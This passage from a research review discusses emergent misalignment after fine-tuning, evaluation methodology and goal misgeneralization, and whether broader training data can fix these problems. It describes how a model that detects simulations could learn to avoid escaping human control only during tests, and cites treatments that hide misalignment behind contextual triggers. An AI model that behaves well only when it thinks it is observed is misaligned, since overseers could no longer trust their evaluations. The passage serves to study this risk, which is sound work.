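Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that most studies use no more than about fifty test questions, and that the reported rate of misalignment can depend substantially on the automatic judge and its thresholds. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out items on the subject of the fine-tuning. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers in place of the bad ones.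 These controls showed almost no effect, which is good evidence that the bad answers caused the change. Models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in which behaviours had become worse. They trained each combination of model and dataset with only one seed, so some of those differences may be due to chance.

### Whether broader training data would be enough

One position is that developers can fix these problems by training on more varied situations. For a language model, these could include decisions about whether to accept being shut down or how to use unexpected power, in many different contexts. The CoinRun results support this, because a few informative levels fixed a problem that thousands of ordinary ones had not. The results with coins in the rightmost 20% also show that training need not cover every case. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 200 good examples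 suppressed all the misalignment from insecure code that their test could measure.

The opposing position is that developers cannot sample some situations before deployment. They can simulate an opportunity for a system to escape human control, but they can't safely offer a real one. If the system can detect the simulation, "never escape" and "never escape during a test" earn the same reward in every training example. More such simulations would not distinguish the two rules, just as more levels with the coin at the end would not have distinguished going to the coin from going to the wall.

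Supporters of broader training can reply that simulations may become too realistic to detect, or that training may favour the simpler rule, which has no condition about tests. Either is possible, but a good score on further simulations would not confirm it. There is already evidence that a remedy can work only in familiar contexts. Domingues and colleagues cite work showing that some treatments for emergent misalignment produce models that pass the standard tests but misbehave when a prompt contains certain cues. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes this as hiding the problem behind "contextual triggers".

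Abdel Sadek and colleagues' guarantee has the same limitation. It assumes that the adversary can reach distinguishing levels during training and that the reward there is correct. If no such levels are available before deployment, the researchers suggest other approaches, such as having the agent ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations. The agent must then recognise those situations reliably, and it cannot do so from disagreement within an ensemble if the members share the same errors.
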